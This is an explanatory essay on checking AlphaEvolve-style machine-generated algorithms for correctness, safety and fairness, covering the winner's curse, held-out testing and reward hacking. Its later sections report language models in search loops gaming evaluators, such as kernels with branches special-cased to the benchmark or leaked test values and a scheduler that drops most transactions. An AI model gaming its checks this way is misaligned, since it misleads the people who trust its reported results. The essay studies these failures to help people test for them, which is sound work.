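# Checking machine-generated algorithms for safety and fairness before deployment: methods and their limits

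## What is being checked, and what counts as evidence

A machine-generated algorithm is a program that a language model wrote, either alone or inside an automated search, and whose source code people can read and run. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) describes companies that already use code from AlphaEvolve, Google's search system for algorithms, to forecast a shop's demand or route staff through a warehouse. Before an organisation lets a program like this make decisions, it needs evidence that the program does its job, does no harm and treats people fairly. Most methods for getting that evidence are older than language models, since engineers have tested programs and proved things about them for decades. The code's origin is new, because it may be that no person has thought through any line of it, and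 a search may have picked it out of thousands of candidates for its score alone.

### From a request to a program

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each token (a word, part of a word or symbol) that might come next. To generate a program, software gives the model the request, draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until the program is complete. Training makes the output look like sensible code. Developers first fit the network to a very large body of text and code, then tune it on instructions paired with good responses. Many also apply reinforcement learning, which runs the generated code and adjusts the network to make successful code more probable. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) covers both instruction tuning and reinforcement learning.

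A language model generates a program by sampling tokens, without running the program or comparing it with what the person wanted. A wrong program can be as probable a piece of text as a right one, and the same request may produce a different program next time. Coding agents partly address this problem. *The End of Code Review* (2026) defines an agent as a language model in a loop with tools that reads and writes files, executes commands, runs tests and continues until it reaches a goal or a stopping condition.

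### The search loop

An automated search also runs the code the model writes, but it ranks the results by a numerical score and continues after finding a program that works. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, users must supply working code that could be improved, since the service does not turn a plain-language description into code. A Google tutorial uses the small geometry problem of placing 26 circles in a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible.

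1. A person writes a seed program, however crude, and an evaluator, which is the code that runs a candidate program and returns its fitness score. Here the seed arranges the circles in rings, and the fitness score is the sum of the radii.
2. The search software picks earlier programs from a database and puts their code and scores into a prompt.
3. The language model proposes a change. It can alter only the code between two markers, and the evaluator lies outside them.
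4. The evaluator runs the changed program. If any circles overlap or stick out of the square, it returns minus infinity, along with a note on the fault that goes into later prompts.
5. The software stores the new program with its score and draws the next parents mostly from the high scorers.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the budget runs out. The tutorial stops after 10 candidates. Engineers at the payments company Klarna, whom Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius quote, report a search of nearly 6,000.

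The finite set of cases on which the evaluator scores candidates is the selection set. In the circle problem it has one member.

The idea comes from genetic programming, in which software makes random edits to a population of programs and keeps the better ones. Most random edits break the code. *The boring truth about AlphaEvolve*, an academic's commentary, describes the newer systems as genetic programming in which a language model makes the edits. It adds that the resulting programs tend to be complete and readable, which the older ones often were not.

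Google DeepMind's FunSearch took this approach to open problems in mathematics. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, kept a hand-written program skeleton fixed and let the search rewrite one short function inside it. Each prompt held two earlier versions of that function, the lower-scoring one first, followed by the header of a third version for the model to complete. The evaluator discarded programs that crashed, exceeded time or memory limits, or gave invalid output. A typical result took about a million samples from the model.

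Selection in FunSearch follows an explicit formula. The software groups programs with identical scores on every input into a cluster, and picks cluster *i*, whose overall score is sᵢ, with probability

Pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T).

The temperature T controls how strongly the score affects which cluster the search picks. At a high T, all clusters have nearly equal chances, while at a low T the search almost always picks the cluster with the best score. Within a cluster, it is more likely to pick shorter programs.

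*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor to FunSearch. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, whereas AlphaEvolve can evolve whole files of several hundred lines in any language, optimize for several scores at once and spend hours evaluating one candidate. It also needs only thousands of model samples, where FunSearch needed millions. For anyone who has to check the output, the added length matters most, because a person can read 20 lines closely in a few minutes but not several hundred.

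Google supplies the models, the database and the prompts. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, the customer is responsible for the evaluator. The evaluator defines success, so a flaw in it can lead to reward hacking, in which a program raises its score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

### Why the finished program is the thing to check

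FunSearch's two best-known results differ in what their scores prove. The first is a program that generates a cap set, in this case a collection of 512 points in eight dimensions with no three in a line. A computer can check all of the roughly 22 million triples, so nobody needs to trust the program, the model or the search. The second is a rule for bin packing, the problem of fitting items of various sizes into as few bins as possible as they arrive. On test instances with 100,000 items, the rule used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, against 3.79% for a standard method, best fit. That margin is impressive, but the result is the rule itself, and people will run it on items that no one has yet seen. Nearly every algorithm meant for deployment will likewise run on inputs that were not tested.

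Fortunately, a program is a much easier object to examine than the model that wrote it. Its text stays the same from one run to the next, and its language has defined rules, so people can reason about what it will do on inputs they have not tried. For a neural network, Romera-Paredes and colleagues note, checking that a design meets its specification is notoriously hard. Novikov and colleagues give the same kind of reason for preferring evolved code to a neural policy when they needed a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule fits in seven lines. Let *c* be the job's CPU request divided by the machine's free CPU, and *m* the same ratio for memory. The machine's priority is then

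−(c + m + m/c + c/m).

School algebra is enough to work out what this rule does. The last two terms add up to their minimum, 2, when *c* equals *m*, so the rule ranks a machine higher if the job would use equal proportions of its free CPU and free memory. The first two terms push jobs towards emptier machines. A careful reader will also notice that a job requesting zero memory would cause a division by zero, and will want to check whether the scheduler can ever pass one in. Testing the rule in a simulator would not reveal this problem unless the simulation included such a job.

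This advantage shrinks if the program calls a language model while it runs, because its behaviour then depends on something outside its own code. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) allowed such calls in one group of experiments in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*.

### Correct, safe and fair

A program is correct if it fulfills its purpose. It is safe if it causes no unacceptable harm, including harm to the system it runs on, so a program that fills the disk or never stops is unsafe even if every answer it gives is right. It is fair if it does not wrongly disadvantage people. The definition needs the word "wrongly" because any program that ranks applicants for something scarce must put some people behind others, and the dispute is always about the grounds for doing so.

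A program can be correct, safe or fair and lack the other two properties. Suppose a courier firm wants as few late parcels as possible, and its scheduling program achieves this by assigning sixteen-hour shifts and giving the worst of them to part-time drivers, most of whom are women. The program is correct, but it is neither safe nor fair. A program that should allocate office parking by length of service but sorts by surname instead is safe, but it is incorrect, and it is unfair to colleagues with names like Zhang and Zhou, who are left without a space every year. An infusion pump program that multiplies every patient's dose by ten is fair in that it treats all patients alike, but it is incorrect and unsafe.

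Software engineers have long distinguished reliability from safety. Fort Hays State University's *CSCI 441*, course notes on Ian Sommerville's textbook, ties reliability to a specification, a precise statement of what a program must and must not do. It defines safety as the absence of damage, whether or not the system conforms to its specification. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, interactions between components can cause an accident even when every component is completely reliable.

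Simple programming errors also cause accidents. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave six known massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*). In one of its faults, the software repeatedly added 1 to a one-byte variable during set-up, and checked the position of a component in the beam's path only if the variable was not zero. Because one byte can hold nothing above 255, the variable returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the software skipped the check.

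### A function that ranks applicants for housing aid

The same mistake can occur in a program that controls no machinery. For example, a city might use a search to find a function that ranks applicants for housing aid. The function takes an applicant's income, household size, months waiting and postcode, and returns a priority from 0 to 100. During the search, an evaluator scores each candidate function by how closely it agrees with the city's past allocation decisions. This is a realistic choice of score. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius quote a vice president of the chemicals company BASF as saying that AlphaEvolve let the company copy the human decisions behind its daily operations.

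The winning function stores the number of months an applicant has waited in eight bits, so the count goes up to 255 and then returns to 0. An applicant who has waited 256 months, which is more than 21 years, is therefore treated as someone who applied today.

If nobody in the selection set had waited that long, the fault does not lower the fitness score. In FunSearch, a version with the eight-bit counter and a version with a sound one would have identical scores on every input in that set, so both would land in the same cluster. The search would then tend to favour the shorter version, even if the difference was only a few characters.

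The city presumably wants to help the people in greatest need, but the evaluator measured how closely the function matched what city officers did in the past. If those officers neglected certain districts, a function that also neglects them scores well. The function can do this by using postcode, which may also act as a proxy, a permitted input that carries information about a protected attribute such as race.

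### Four kinds of evidence

The evidence that people can gather about a program comes in four kinds, and each covers something different.

- Observed examples cover the inputs on which someone has actually run the program, and no others.
- A statistical estimate covers the program's average behaviour, within a margin of error, over the population that supplied the sample.
- A proof covers every input that the specification allows, for the property that the specification states and on the assumptions that the proof makes.
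- Containment, for instance in a sandbox that limits the files, networks and resources within the program's reach, covers what the program can do to its surroundings, whatever its code contains.

Working engineers classify checks differently. Rinard (2026), in *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler*, lists testing, checked computations, formal verification and audits as the prominent ways to validate code from agents. Testing supplies observed examples, or an estimate if the test cases are properly sampled, and an audit may draw on any of the four kinds of evidence. Formal verification is proof that a machine has checked. A checked computation is close to a proof about a single output. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) gives an example. The exponent, omega, describes how fast the number of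 operations needed to multiply matrices grows with their size, and the work used AlphaEvolve to improve a program that computes an upper bound on it. Because the program uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds, a separate step converted the solution to exact fractions and replaced every logarithm with a fraction rounded in the safe direction, so that numerical error could not make the bound too low.

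Evidence of one kind, such as test results, often prompts a search for another, such as a proof. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small Kakeya sets, which are sets of points in a finite space that contain a line in every direction, and scored each construction on many large prime numbers. Good scores on those primes did not prove that a construction would work for others. For one construction in three dimensions, a second AI system derived a proof that covered the whole family of primes, and a third turned it into a form that the proof-checking program Lean could verify. In four dimensions, the proof was too hard for the third system, so the mathematicians had to check it by hand.

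The faults in the housing function call for different kinds of evidence. An observed example reveals the eight-bit counter only if someone tries an applicant who has waited more than 255 months. An estimate of average agreement would barely change, because such applicants are rare. An attempt to prove that a longer wait never lowers anyone's priority, other things equal, would fail at the step from 255 to 256 months, provided that waiting time affects the score. Containment would not catch the fault, because a wrong number breaks no limit. For the postcode, the order of usefulness among these kinds of evidence is nearly reversed. A comparison of average priorities between groups can reveal a disparity, while a proof is no help until someone has specified what fair treatment requires.

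It also matters who produced the evidence. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) points out that tools now commonly generate tests along with the code, and that tests from the same source as the code are not independent evidence for it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) explains that generated tests can share the agent's mistaken assumptions. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) gives examples from a project in which AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote tens of thousands of lines of checking software and proofs. One parser passed all its tests, but so did three deliberately broken variants. Another check, meant to compare files, compared none because the file names were wrong; the agent that assembled the parts found and reported this error. Independent review and tests outside the agents' control caught other faults that the agents' own checks had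 missed. The project's rule was to count a check as evidence only if the agents could not influence it.

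## How choosing the highest score overstates a program's quality

The fitness score that an automated search reports for its winning program usually overstates the program's quality, even if the evaluator has no faults and no program exploits it. The search keeps the candidate with the highest score, and a candidate can score highest because it is good, because it was lucky on the cases in the selection set, or both. Statisticians call this overstatement the winner's curse.

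### Quality, noise and the best of K

A program's true quality is the average score it would get over all the cases it will meet in use. Its fitness score estimates that average from a finite selection set, and the gap between the two is measurement noise. Some of the noise comes from which cases happen to be in the set. More can come from the evaluation, for example if the evaluator draws a new random workload each time it runs a scheduling program. The circle-packing problem has no noise because its selection set contains the only case. In the housing example, if a candidate function agrees with the city's officers on 80% of all decisions, its score on 100 past applicants will typically be off by about 4 percentage points, since the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04.

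To calculate the size of the overstatement, suppose that a search produces K candidates independently. Their true qualities are normally distributed (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation s, and the noise in each score is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation u.

1. Quality and noise vary independently, so their variances add. The scores have variance σ² = s² + u².
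2. True differences between candidates account for a share h² = s²/σ² of that variance.
3. The highest of K scores lies on average κ standard deviations above the mean, where κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16 and 3.24 for 1,000. The winner's expected score is therefore m + σκ.
4. If a candidate scores d points above the mean, its expected true quality is only h²d points above the mean, because on average a fraction h² of any lead comes from quality and the rest from luck. The winner's expected true quality is therefore m + h²σκ.
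5. The difference between the winner's expected score and its expected quality is the overstatement, (1 − h²)·σ·κ.

With a true spread of 2 points, noise of 4 points and 16 candidates, σ² = 4 + 16 = 20, so σ is about 4.47 and h² = 4/20 = 0.2. The winner scores about 7.9 points above the average candidate, but its true quality is only about 1.6 points above average. The other 6.3 points are luck. The table repeats the calculation for a longer search and for a less noisy evaluator, keeping the true spread at 2 points.

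| Candidates | Noise in each score | Winner's apparent lead | Winner's true lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 points | 7.90 | 1.58 | 6.32 |
| 1,000 | 4 points | 14.50 | 2.90 | 11.60 |
| 16 | 1 point | 3.95 | 3.16 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 1 point | 7.25 | 5.80 | 1.45 |

When the noise is 4 points, increasing the number of candidates from 16 to 1,000 raises the winner's score by 6.6 points but its true quality by only 1.3. With 16 candidates, reducing the noise from 4 points to 1 doubles the winner's true lead over the average candidate, because the search more often picks a good candidate.

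Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, prove a slightly more general version of the formula and connect it to the breeder's equation, which animal breeders use to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage will show up in the offspring. Their version separates out the error that all candidates share. If the 100 applicants are easy cases, every candidate's score rises without changing their order, so u should include only the noise that differs between candidates. For the housing function, u reaches 4 points only if the candidates' mistakes are unrelated. The independence assumption is also an idealization, since a search derives later candidates from earlier ones.

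Under the formula, selection is still useful when the candidates really differ, because the winner's expected true lead is then positive. For example, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a program chosen on only 60 examples was markedly more robust than the average candidate on unseen tasks that involved using tools. In the other half of the comparison, the program did only about as well as the average, and the paper describes one program on one benchmark as thin evidence.

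### What Hu and Tang measured

Hu and Tang studied loops in which small language models from the Qwen family improve their own instructions. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types, sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types, and solving school arithmetic problems. Each loop started from a one-sentence instruction. In every generation, the model saw the current instruction and four examples of its failures, and wrote four new versions. The loop scored these on a selection set that it reused throughout, and adopted the best one if it scored higher than the current instruction, a rule Hu and Tang call greedy acceptance. They measured true quality on 600 items that had no influence on the loop.

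They fixed the design and hypotheses of their main study in writing before the first run. The study covered four combinations of model and task, with eight runs of each arrangement. When the selection set had only 16 items, the loops' final scores were 13 to 20 points higher than their accuracy on the held-out items. A set of 256 items reduced this gap to between 1 and 5 points. The result was starkest for the bank messages, where, with 16 items, the loops' own scores rose by 12.5 points on average while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

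In separate runs, Hu and Tang scored every candidate on held-out data. The first rewrite often helped, but only 4 to 39% of later rewrites improved on the current instruction. On average, these later rewrites lowered the score by 0.2 to 13.5 points, depending on the model and task.

Harmful proposals worsen the winner's curse, because a harmful change can win a comparison only when noise makes it look better than it is. Suppose a single proposal makes a program 4 points worse and the noise in the comparison is also 4 points. The proposal passes about 16% of the time. When it passes, its average measured gain is about 2 points, which overstates its true effect by about 6 points, even though only one proposal was tested.

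Hu and Tang used the same runs to check the formula. They split the held-out items in two, picked the candidate from each generation that scored best on the first part, and measured its lead over the generation's average on both parts. With 16 items in the first part, only 1 to 51% of the winner's measured lead was real. Across nine settings and several set sizes, the normal-distribution model predicted this share with an average error of 0.064. The error fell to 0.034 when they replaced the normal distribution with the actual distribution of effects, which included occasional disastrous rewrites.

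Hu and Tang tested three rules that require stronger evidence before adopting a change, and none reliably beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. The rules were a statistical significance test, a rule that chose a candidate on half the selection set and confirmed it on the other half, and a threshold calibrated on pilot runs. With 16 items, the calibrated threshold ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average and the confirmation rule 1.6 points below, though neither difference was statistically significant. The significance test was so strict that it missed most of the available improvement on question sorting.

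One possible reason is that greedy acceptance automatically becomes stricter when it reuses the same items. An instruction that won partly by luck keeps its inflated score on those items, so later candidates have to beat that score. Hu and Tang saw patterns consistent with this explanation but did not isolate the mechanism.

### Evidence from evolved code

Those loops rewrote instructions rather than algorithms, and Hu and Tang examined no coding tasks. The formula is the same for any kind of candidate, but the size of the effect can vary from one kind to another because it depends on how noisy the evaluator is and how much the candidates differ.

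Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found the effect in agent scaffolds, which are programs that solve a problem through a series of calls to a language model. The searches chose scaffolds by their accuracy on competition mathematics questions from one year, and Gideoni and colleagues tested them on questions from the next. Accuracy fell by more than 10% for every search method, against about 5% for simple hand-written scaffolds that took a majority vote among several answers. The second year's questions may have been harder, which would explain part of the drop. But the chosen scaffolds were also less accurate than the searches had reported when they were run ten more times on the original questions, so the earlier scores must have been partly due to lucky runs.

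The same problem has occurred with AlphaEvolve. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a search over about 2,500 designs for a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, in this case to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The search produced a better probe, but it improved less on test data than the falling error during the search had suggested. The paper attributes a large early drop in that error to "climbing randomness", meaning that some random starting points for a probe's training happen to give better scores. Its remedy was to train each design from several starting points before scoring it.

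Many conventional algorithms are deterministic, so rerunning them on the same cases gives the same score. This removes noise between runs but not noise from the choice of cases, which can be large because selection sets in algorithm search are often very small. In *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026), for instance, the search scored candidates on five problem instances. A program's score on those five may be a poor predictor of its performance on other instances.

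### Properties that the score leaves out

An unlimited selection set would eliminate the winner's curse, but a search could still select only for what its score measures, which is a separate problem.

The housing function, scored on its agreement with past decisions, shows how this works. If treating districts even-handedly were unrelated to agreement, the search would be as likely to pick an even-handed function as a random draw would. But if past officers neglected some districts, even-handed functions tend to agree less with past decisions. A function that copies the neglect might agree with 84% of all decisions, while one that ignores postcode agrees with 81%, so the search would prefer the function that copies the neglect.

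More data makes this worse, because the evaluator scores how well each function imitates the officers, and a larger set of past applicants measures that more accurately. If the noise in each score is 4 points and the errors are independent, the even-handed function still beats its rival about 30% of the time, by luck. With sixteen times as many applicants, the noise would fall to 1 point and the even-handed function would win only about 2% of the time.

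The earlier calculation also applies to a property the score doesn't measure. Let r be the correlation between the score and that property among the candidates, and let both follow normal distributions. Choosing the best of K candidates by score then shifts the property's expected value by r·κ standard deviations. If r = 0, the expected value doesn't change. If r is negative, searching more candidates makes the expected result worse. With r = −0.3, a winner chosen from 16 candidates is expected to be about half a standard deviation worse than average on that property, and a winner chosen from 1,000 about one standard deviation worse.

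In one real case, an evaluator for database transaction schedules rewarded those that finished quickly but did not check that they included every transaction. Including them all took longer, so leaving some out could raise the score. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, report that the best program scored five times the baseline by scheduling 3 of 300 transactions. In a companion paper, *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), they found this extreme shortcut in only two of the forty runs of one search method, while another method's best program scheduled every transaction. But each extra run is another chance to find a program that drops the unmeasured property, and one such program is enough to produce the highest score.

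A positive correlation offers some protection, but it may hold only for the kinds of program that someone has checked. *Evolving Semantic Indexes for Generative Retrieval* (2026) used a small model's score, which took little compute to obtain, to guide a search for document-retrieval programs meant for a much larger model. Among 21 programs from one search, the small model's score ranked candidates almost as the large model did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. When the search could also change the large model's training objective, the score became actively misleading. The correlation was good evidence for trusting the score in the narrower search, but it did not justify relying on the score in the wider one.

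### Larger sets, fresh sets and limits on reuse

Enlarging the selection set reduces the noise, but only with the square root of the number of cases, so halving the noise takes four times as many cases. For the scaffolds, Gideoni and colleagues estimated that reducing the standard deviation to half a percentage point would cost more than twenty times as much as the usual evaluation. They recommend scoring all candidates on a small set, then re-scoring only the most promising, such as the top 20%, on a larger one. This method found a scaffold whose performance held up on the test questions.

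A larger selection set can also leave fewer evaluations for searching. Hu and Tang found that using 256 selection items instead of 16 raised the true gain of their 1.5-billion-parameter model on question sorting from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but brought no clear improvement on arithmetic. They also tested GEPA, an existing tool for optimizing prompts, with a fixed budget of 1,000 evaluations. With 256 items, GEPA found only three candidates, and its true gains were no better than with 16. Its reported gains were much more accurate, however. With 16 items, GEPA reported a gain of 38.8 points on question sorting when the true gain was 19.2, while with 256 items the reported and true gains differed by at most 3 points.

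Testing a program on more cases of the same kind also reveals little about how it will perform on a different kind. *EoH-S* (2025) notes that heuristics that excel on most training instances often fail on instances of another size or distribution. A housing function chosen on applicants from quiet years may do badly after a factory closes, even if the city tests it on many more quiet years.

Engineers can avoid reporting an overstated score by freezing the winning program when the search ends and scoring it on held-out cases. Because those cases played no part in selecting the program, luck is as likely to lower the new score as to raise it. In *From Search to Signal* (2026), for example, each search submits the one program with the best training score. The researchers then test it on separate instances, some of them larger, and don't use the results to choose again.

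The fresh score has no systematic bias, but it is still noisy. Hu and Tang scored each loop's starting instruction and its near-final one on 64 unused items. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still about as large as a typical gain. Testing on a fresh set also does not improve the function. The city may learn that its function is mediocre, and if the engineers then adjust the search and test the next winner on the same cases, those cases have started to act as a selection set.

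Comparing several finalists on the fresh set brings back the winner's curse on a smaller scale. To address this, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose freezing a shortlist and repeatedly splitting a separate pool of cases. In each split, they use one part to weight the finalists and the other to measure the result. Averaging over the splits gives an estimate with a confidence interval that accounts for the selection. The guarantee covers only that shortlist and weighting rule, not what a second run of the search would produce.

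Fresh cases are often scarce, so researchers have studied how to reuse a held-out set safely. Testing many programs on the same set is manageable if they are all fixed before anyone sees the data. For k such programs with scores between 0 and 1, a standard bound puts the chance that any average score on n cases is off by more than ε at no more than 2k·exp(−2ε²n). For 6,000 programs, about 2,500 cases are enough to keep every average within 0.05 of its true value with 95% probability. The main difficulty is that a search writes each new program in response to earlier scores, so the programs depend on the data and the bound no longer applies.

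*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents Thresholdout, an algorithm that limits how much each answer reveals about the held-out set. It compares a program's average on the training data with its average on the held-out set. If the two are close, it reports only that. Otherwise, it returns an estimate with random noise added. With n held-out cases, the number of questions it can answer safely grows exponentially with n, provided that the number of times it detects overfitting grows no faster than n². *The Generic Holdout* (2018) identifies this quadratic limit as the method's main restriction. The limit could matter in a program search, where overfitted candidates are common.

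Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler rule for machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit many times against the same data. The organizer reveals a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score, so entrants can't exploit small fluctuations. The guaranteed limit on the error grows very slowly with the number of submissions but shrinks only with the cube root of the number of cases, so halving it takes about eight times the data. In the one real competition they examined, even the ordinary leaderboard had produced little overfitting, which suggests that reusing data often does less harm than the worst case allows. But the protection is weakest for small datasets, where *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack on the Ladder that causes severe overfitting.

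None of these methods helps with a property that the evaluator does not measure. If the city tests its function on 1,000 fresh decisions by the same officers, a function that neglects the same districts will score highly again. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* recommends tracking metrics that the search does not optimize, and investigating when they lag behind the score. The city could track the average priority in each district, for example. This metric remains independent evidence only as long as nobody uses it to choose a function, and the city can track it only if somebody thinks to check districts.

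## Programs that score well by exploiting the evaluator

Reward hacking, unlike the winner's curse, depends on a gap in the evaluator. Most evaluators have gaps, because they check a limited number of cases and properties. A search finds these gaps because it keeps the highest-scoring candidates and builds later ones from them, so a shortcut that outscores a real improvement is kept and built on, even if nobody intended it. In the housing example, a candidate function could contain a list of the 100 past applicants' incomes and postcodes and the officers' decision on each applicant. It would agree with the officers on the whole selection set, but might be useless for other applicants.

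The effect is much older than language models. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising results in machine learning. In one of them, an evolutionary search had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave. The score rewarded any output that looked stable over a two-millisecond sample. The search instead produced a radio receiver, which picked up signals from nearby computers and got a near-perfect score.

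### A precedent in automated program repair

Automated program repair tools fix bugs in other software. GenProg, an early and influential system, used genetic programming to edit a faulty program until it passed its tests, so the tests served as the evaluator. Researchers now call a patch plausible if it passes every test, and correct only if the program then behaves as its developers intended. *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020) reports that early experiments mostly counted plausible patches. Qi and colleagues later showed that the overwhelming majority of plausible patches from GenProg and two similar systems, RSRepair and AE, were incorrect.

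A degenerate patch may just delete code. If a program crashes while saving a file, and no test checks the saved file, removing the save command stops the crash and lets the program pass every test. *E-APR* (2020) notes that manual analyses classed most code-removal patches as overfitted to the tests. It also cites an assessment of more than 67,000 generated patches that found only 900 correct ones, covering 20 bugs. Wrong patches can still be useful, since each one exposes a weakness in the tests.

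*An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) found many more plausible but wrong patches than correct ones among the edits available to GenProg, RSRepair and AE, which partly explains why wrong patches were common. Allowing a wider range of edits makes more correct patches available to the search, but it also makes the search more likely to find a wrong one first and stop there. Patches from better code generators still need a second check. In *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair* (2025), two researchers inspected every patch that passed all the tests before counting it as correct.

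### Gallego's experiment

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, measured how often current language models produce such shortcuts in a search. Each of the 22 tasks, ten from scientific computing and twelve from cryptography, was to write a fast kernel, a program that runs on a graphics processor. A kernel reads its configuration when it runs, such as the problem size or the prime number used in its arithmetic, and the task description required it to handle these values generally. For each task, Gallego chose three configurations for the search and held out a fourth.

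1. The model receives the task description, the best kernel so far and feedback on the previous attempt, and writes a new kernel.
2. The evaluator runs the new kernel on the three search configurations and expresses each speed as a fraction of what the hardware could achieve.
3. The score is the geometric mean of these fractions, or zero if any output is wrong. (If wrong outputs merely cost points, a fast enough kernel could still win.)
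4. The new kernel replaces the old one if its score is higher.
5. After 10 to 15 rounds, the evaluator runs the final kernel on the held-out configuration.

The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. No prompt encouraged them to exploit the evaluator, and they received no results from the held-out configuration. Of 65 completed searches, 53 produced a kernel at least 5% faster than the starting one on the search configurations. In 16 of those 53 (30%), the gain did not transfer to the held-out configuration.

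Gallego sorted the failures into four types and a remaining group that was benign. The table gives one example of each, with speeds relative to the starting kernel.

| What happened | Kernels | Example | Speed in the search | Speed on the held-out configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel tuned only for the search configurations | 9 | Sumcheck, Opus | 8.14× | 0.90× |
| Wrong results outside the search configurations | 2 | Monte Carlo sampling, Opus | 10.6× | Wrong output |
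| Strategy suited only to the search data | 3 | Bucket sorting, Gemini | 6.87× | 1.02× |
| No room left for improvement (benign) | 2 | Number transform, Gemini | 1.40× | 1.01× |
| Branch written for a leaked test | 4, counted as successes | Kyber, GPT-5.5 | 3.92× | 4.08× |

The sumcheck task is a cryptographic calculation with a parameter *d*, which was 2 in all three search configurations. Opus's kernel contains the test `if (d == 2u)`, followed by code tuned for that case. Every other value, including the *d* = 3 of the held-out configuration, goes to a generic loop that is slower than the original kernel. Opus's explanation of the change refers to *d* = 2 as "the benchmark case".

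This kind of tuning doesn't always appear as a branch in the code. For another task, Opus rewrote a shared multiplication routine to use a small lookup table. This worked well in the search configurations, where each thread's code contained three copies of the routine. The held-out configuration needed fifteen copies, too many for the processor's fast registers, and the kernel ran at 0.34 times its original speed.

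In the Monte Carlo task, the search configurations had 8, 16 and 32 dimensions. Opus wrote a version of the code for each and used the 32-dimension version for any other number. The held-out configuration had 24 dimensions, so the kernel computed with 32 dimensions instead and failed the correctness check.

The bucket task adds points on a curve into numbered buckets. In the search data, the points were spread evenly across the buckets. Gemini's kernel assigned each bucket to one of the processor's parallel lanes, which handled that bucket's points one at a time. In the held-out data, about 38% of the points fell in a single bucket, so most lanes had to wait for the lane handling it.

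Three of the task descriptions mistakenly revealed the held-out test configuration, which led to programs with branches written for it. The description for Kyber, an encryption standard, listed the possible values of the modulus *q* as 3329 and 8380417. GPT-5.5's kernel has a specialised branch for each value, `if (q == 3329)` and `else if (q == 8380417)`. The kernel passed the final test, but the result does not show how it would perform with a third modulus.

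The benign failures involved no exploitation. Gemini's number transform was a real improvement, but at the held-out size, memory speed limited both the old and new kernels.

### How serious the failures were

Only two of the 53 winning kernels gave wrong results. All nine kernels tuned for the search configurations gave correct results on the held-out one, but six were 5 to 12% slower than the starting kernel, and two ran at about a third of its speed or less. Programmers often write a fast path for the common case, which is fine if the other cases are rare. It becomes a problem when someone assumes the reported speed applies to every configuration.

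The other 37 wins (70%) transferred. Four of these had branches for a leaked test, and excluding them leaves 33, or 62% of all wins. Some transferred almost perfectly. For a task that multiplies points on a curve, Opus wrote a kernel that read all the curve's parameters from its input. It was 2.70 times as fast as the original in the search and 2.71 times as fast on a different curve. In another task, GPT-5.5 made a kernel 46 times faster in the search and 27 times faster with a different prime. Gemini's kernel for the same task gave wrong results because of one incorrect constant. The pressure that produces shortcuts can therefore also produce general solutions, and the score alone did not distinguish them.

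The 30% figure is a rough estimate. Gallego used one type of chip and usually ran one search for each pairing of task and model. A language model assigned the failure types, and Gallego reviewed them. A second model that had not seen the grades agreed on the type in 15 of 21 cases, and on whether the case was benign in 18. The particular shortcut a search finds also depends partly on chance. When Gallego repeated three of Opus's searches, the new sumcheck kernel had no branch on *d*, but it was tuned for only one of the two primes and lost almost exactly as much speed on the held-out configuration as the original. Another search reproduced its successful transfer, and the third no longer produced a win.

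### Removing the leaked configuration

To test whether the leaks had caused the special branches, Gallego reran the three affected tasks with all three models, once with the original description and once with the held-out configuration removed from it. Nothing else changed. Four of the nine winning kernels produced with the original description had a branch written for the held-out configuration, and all four branches disappeared when the configuration was removed.

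In the runs without the leak, GPT-5.5 wrote one new branch, for a 32-byte hash. That happened to be the held-out value, but it is also a standard size that a model can know from its training. The kernel was well tuned for every size it covered, and its gain transferred.

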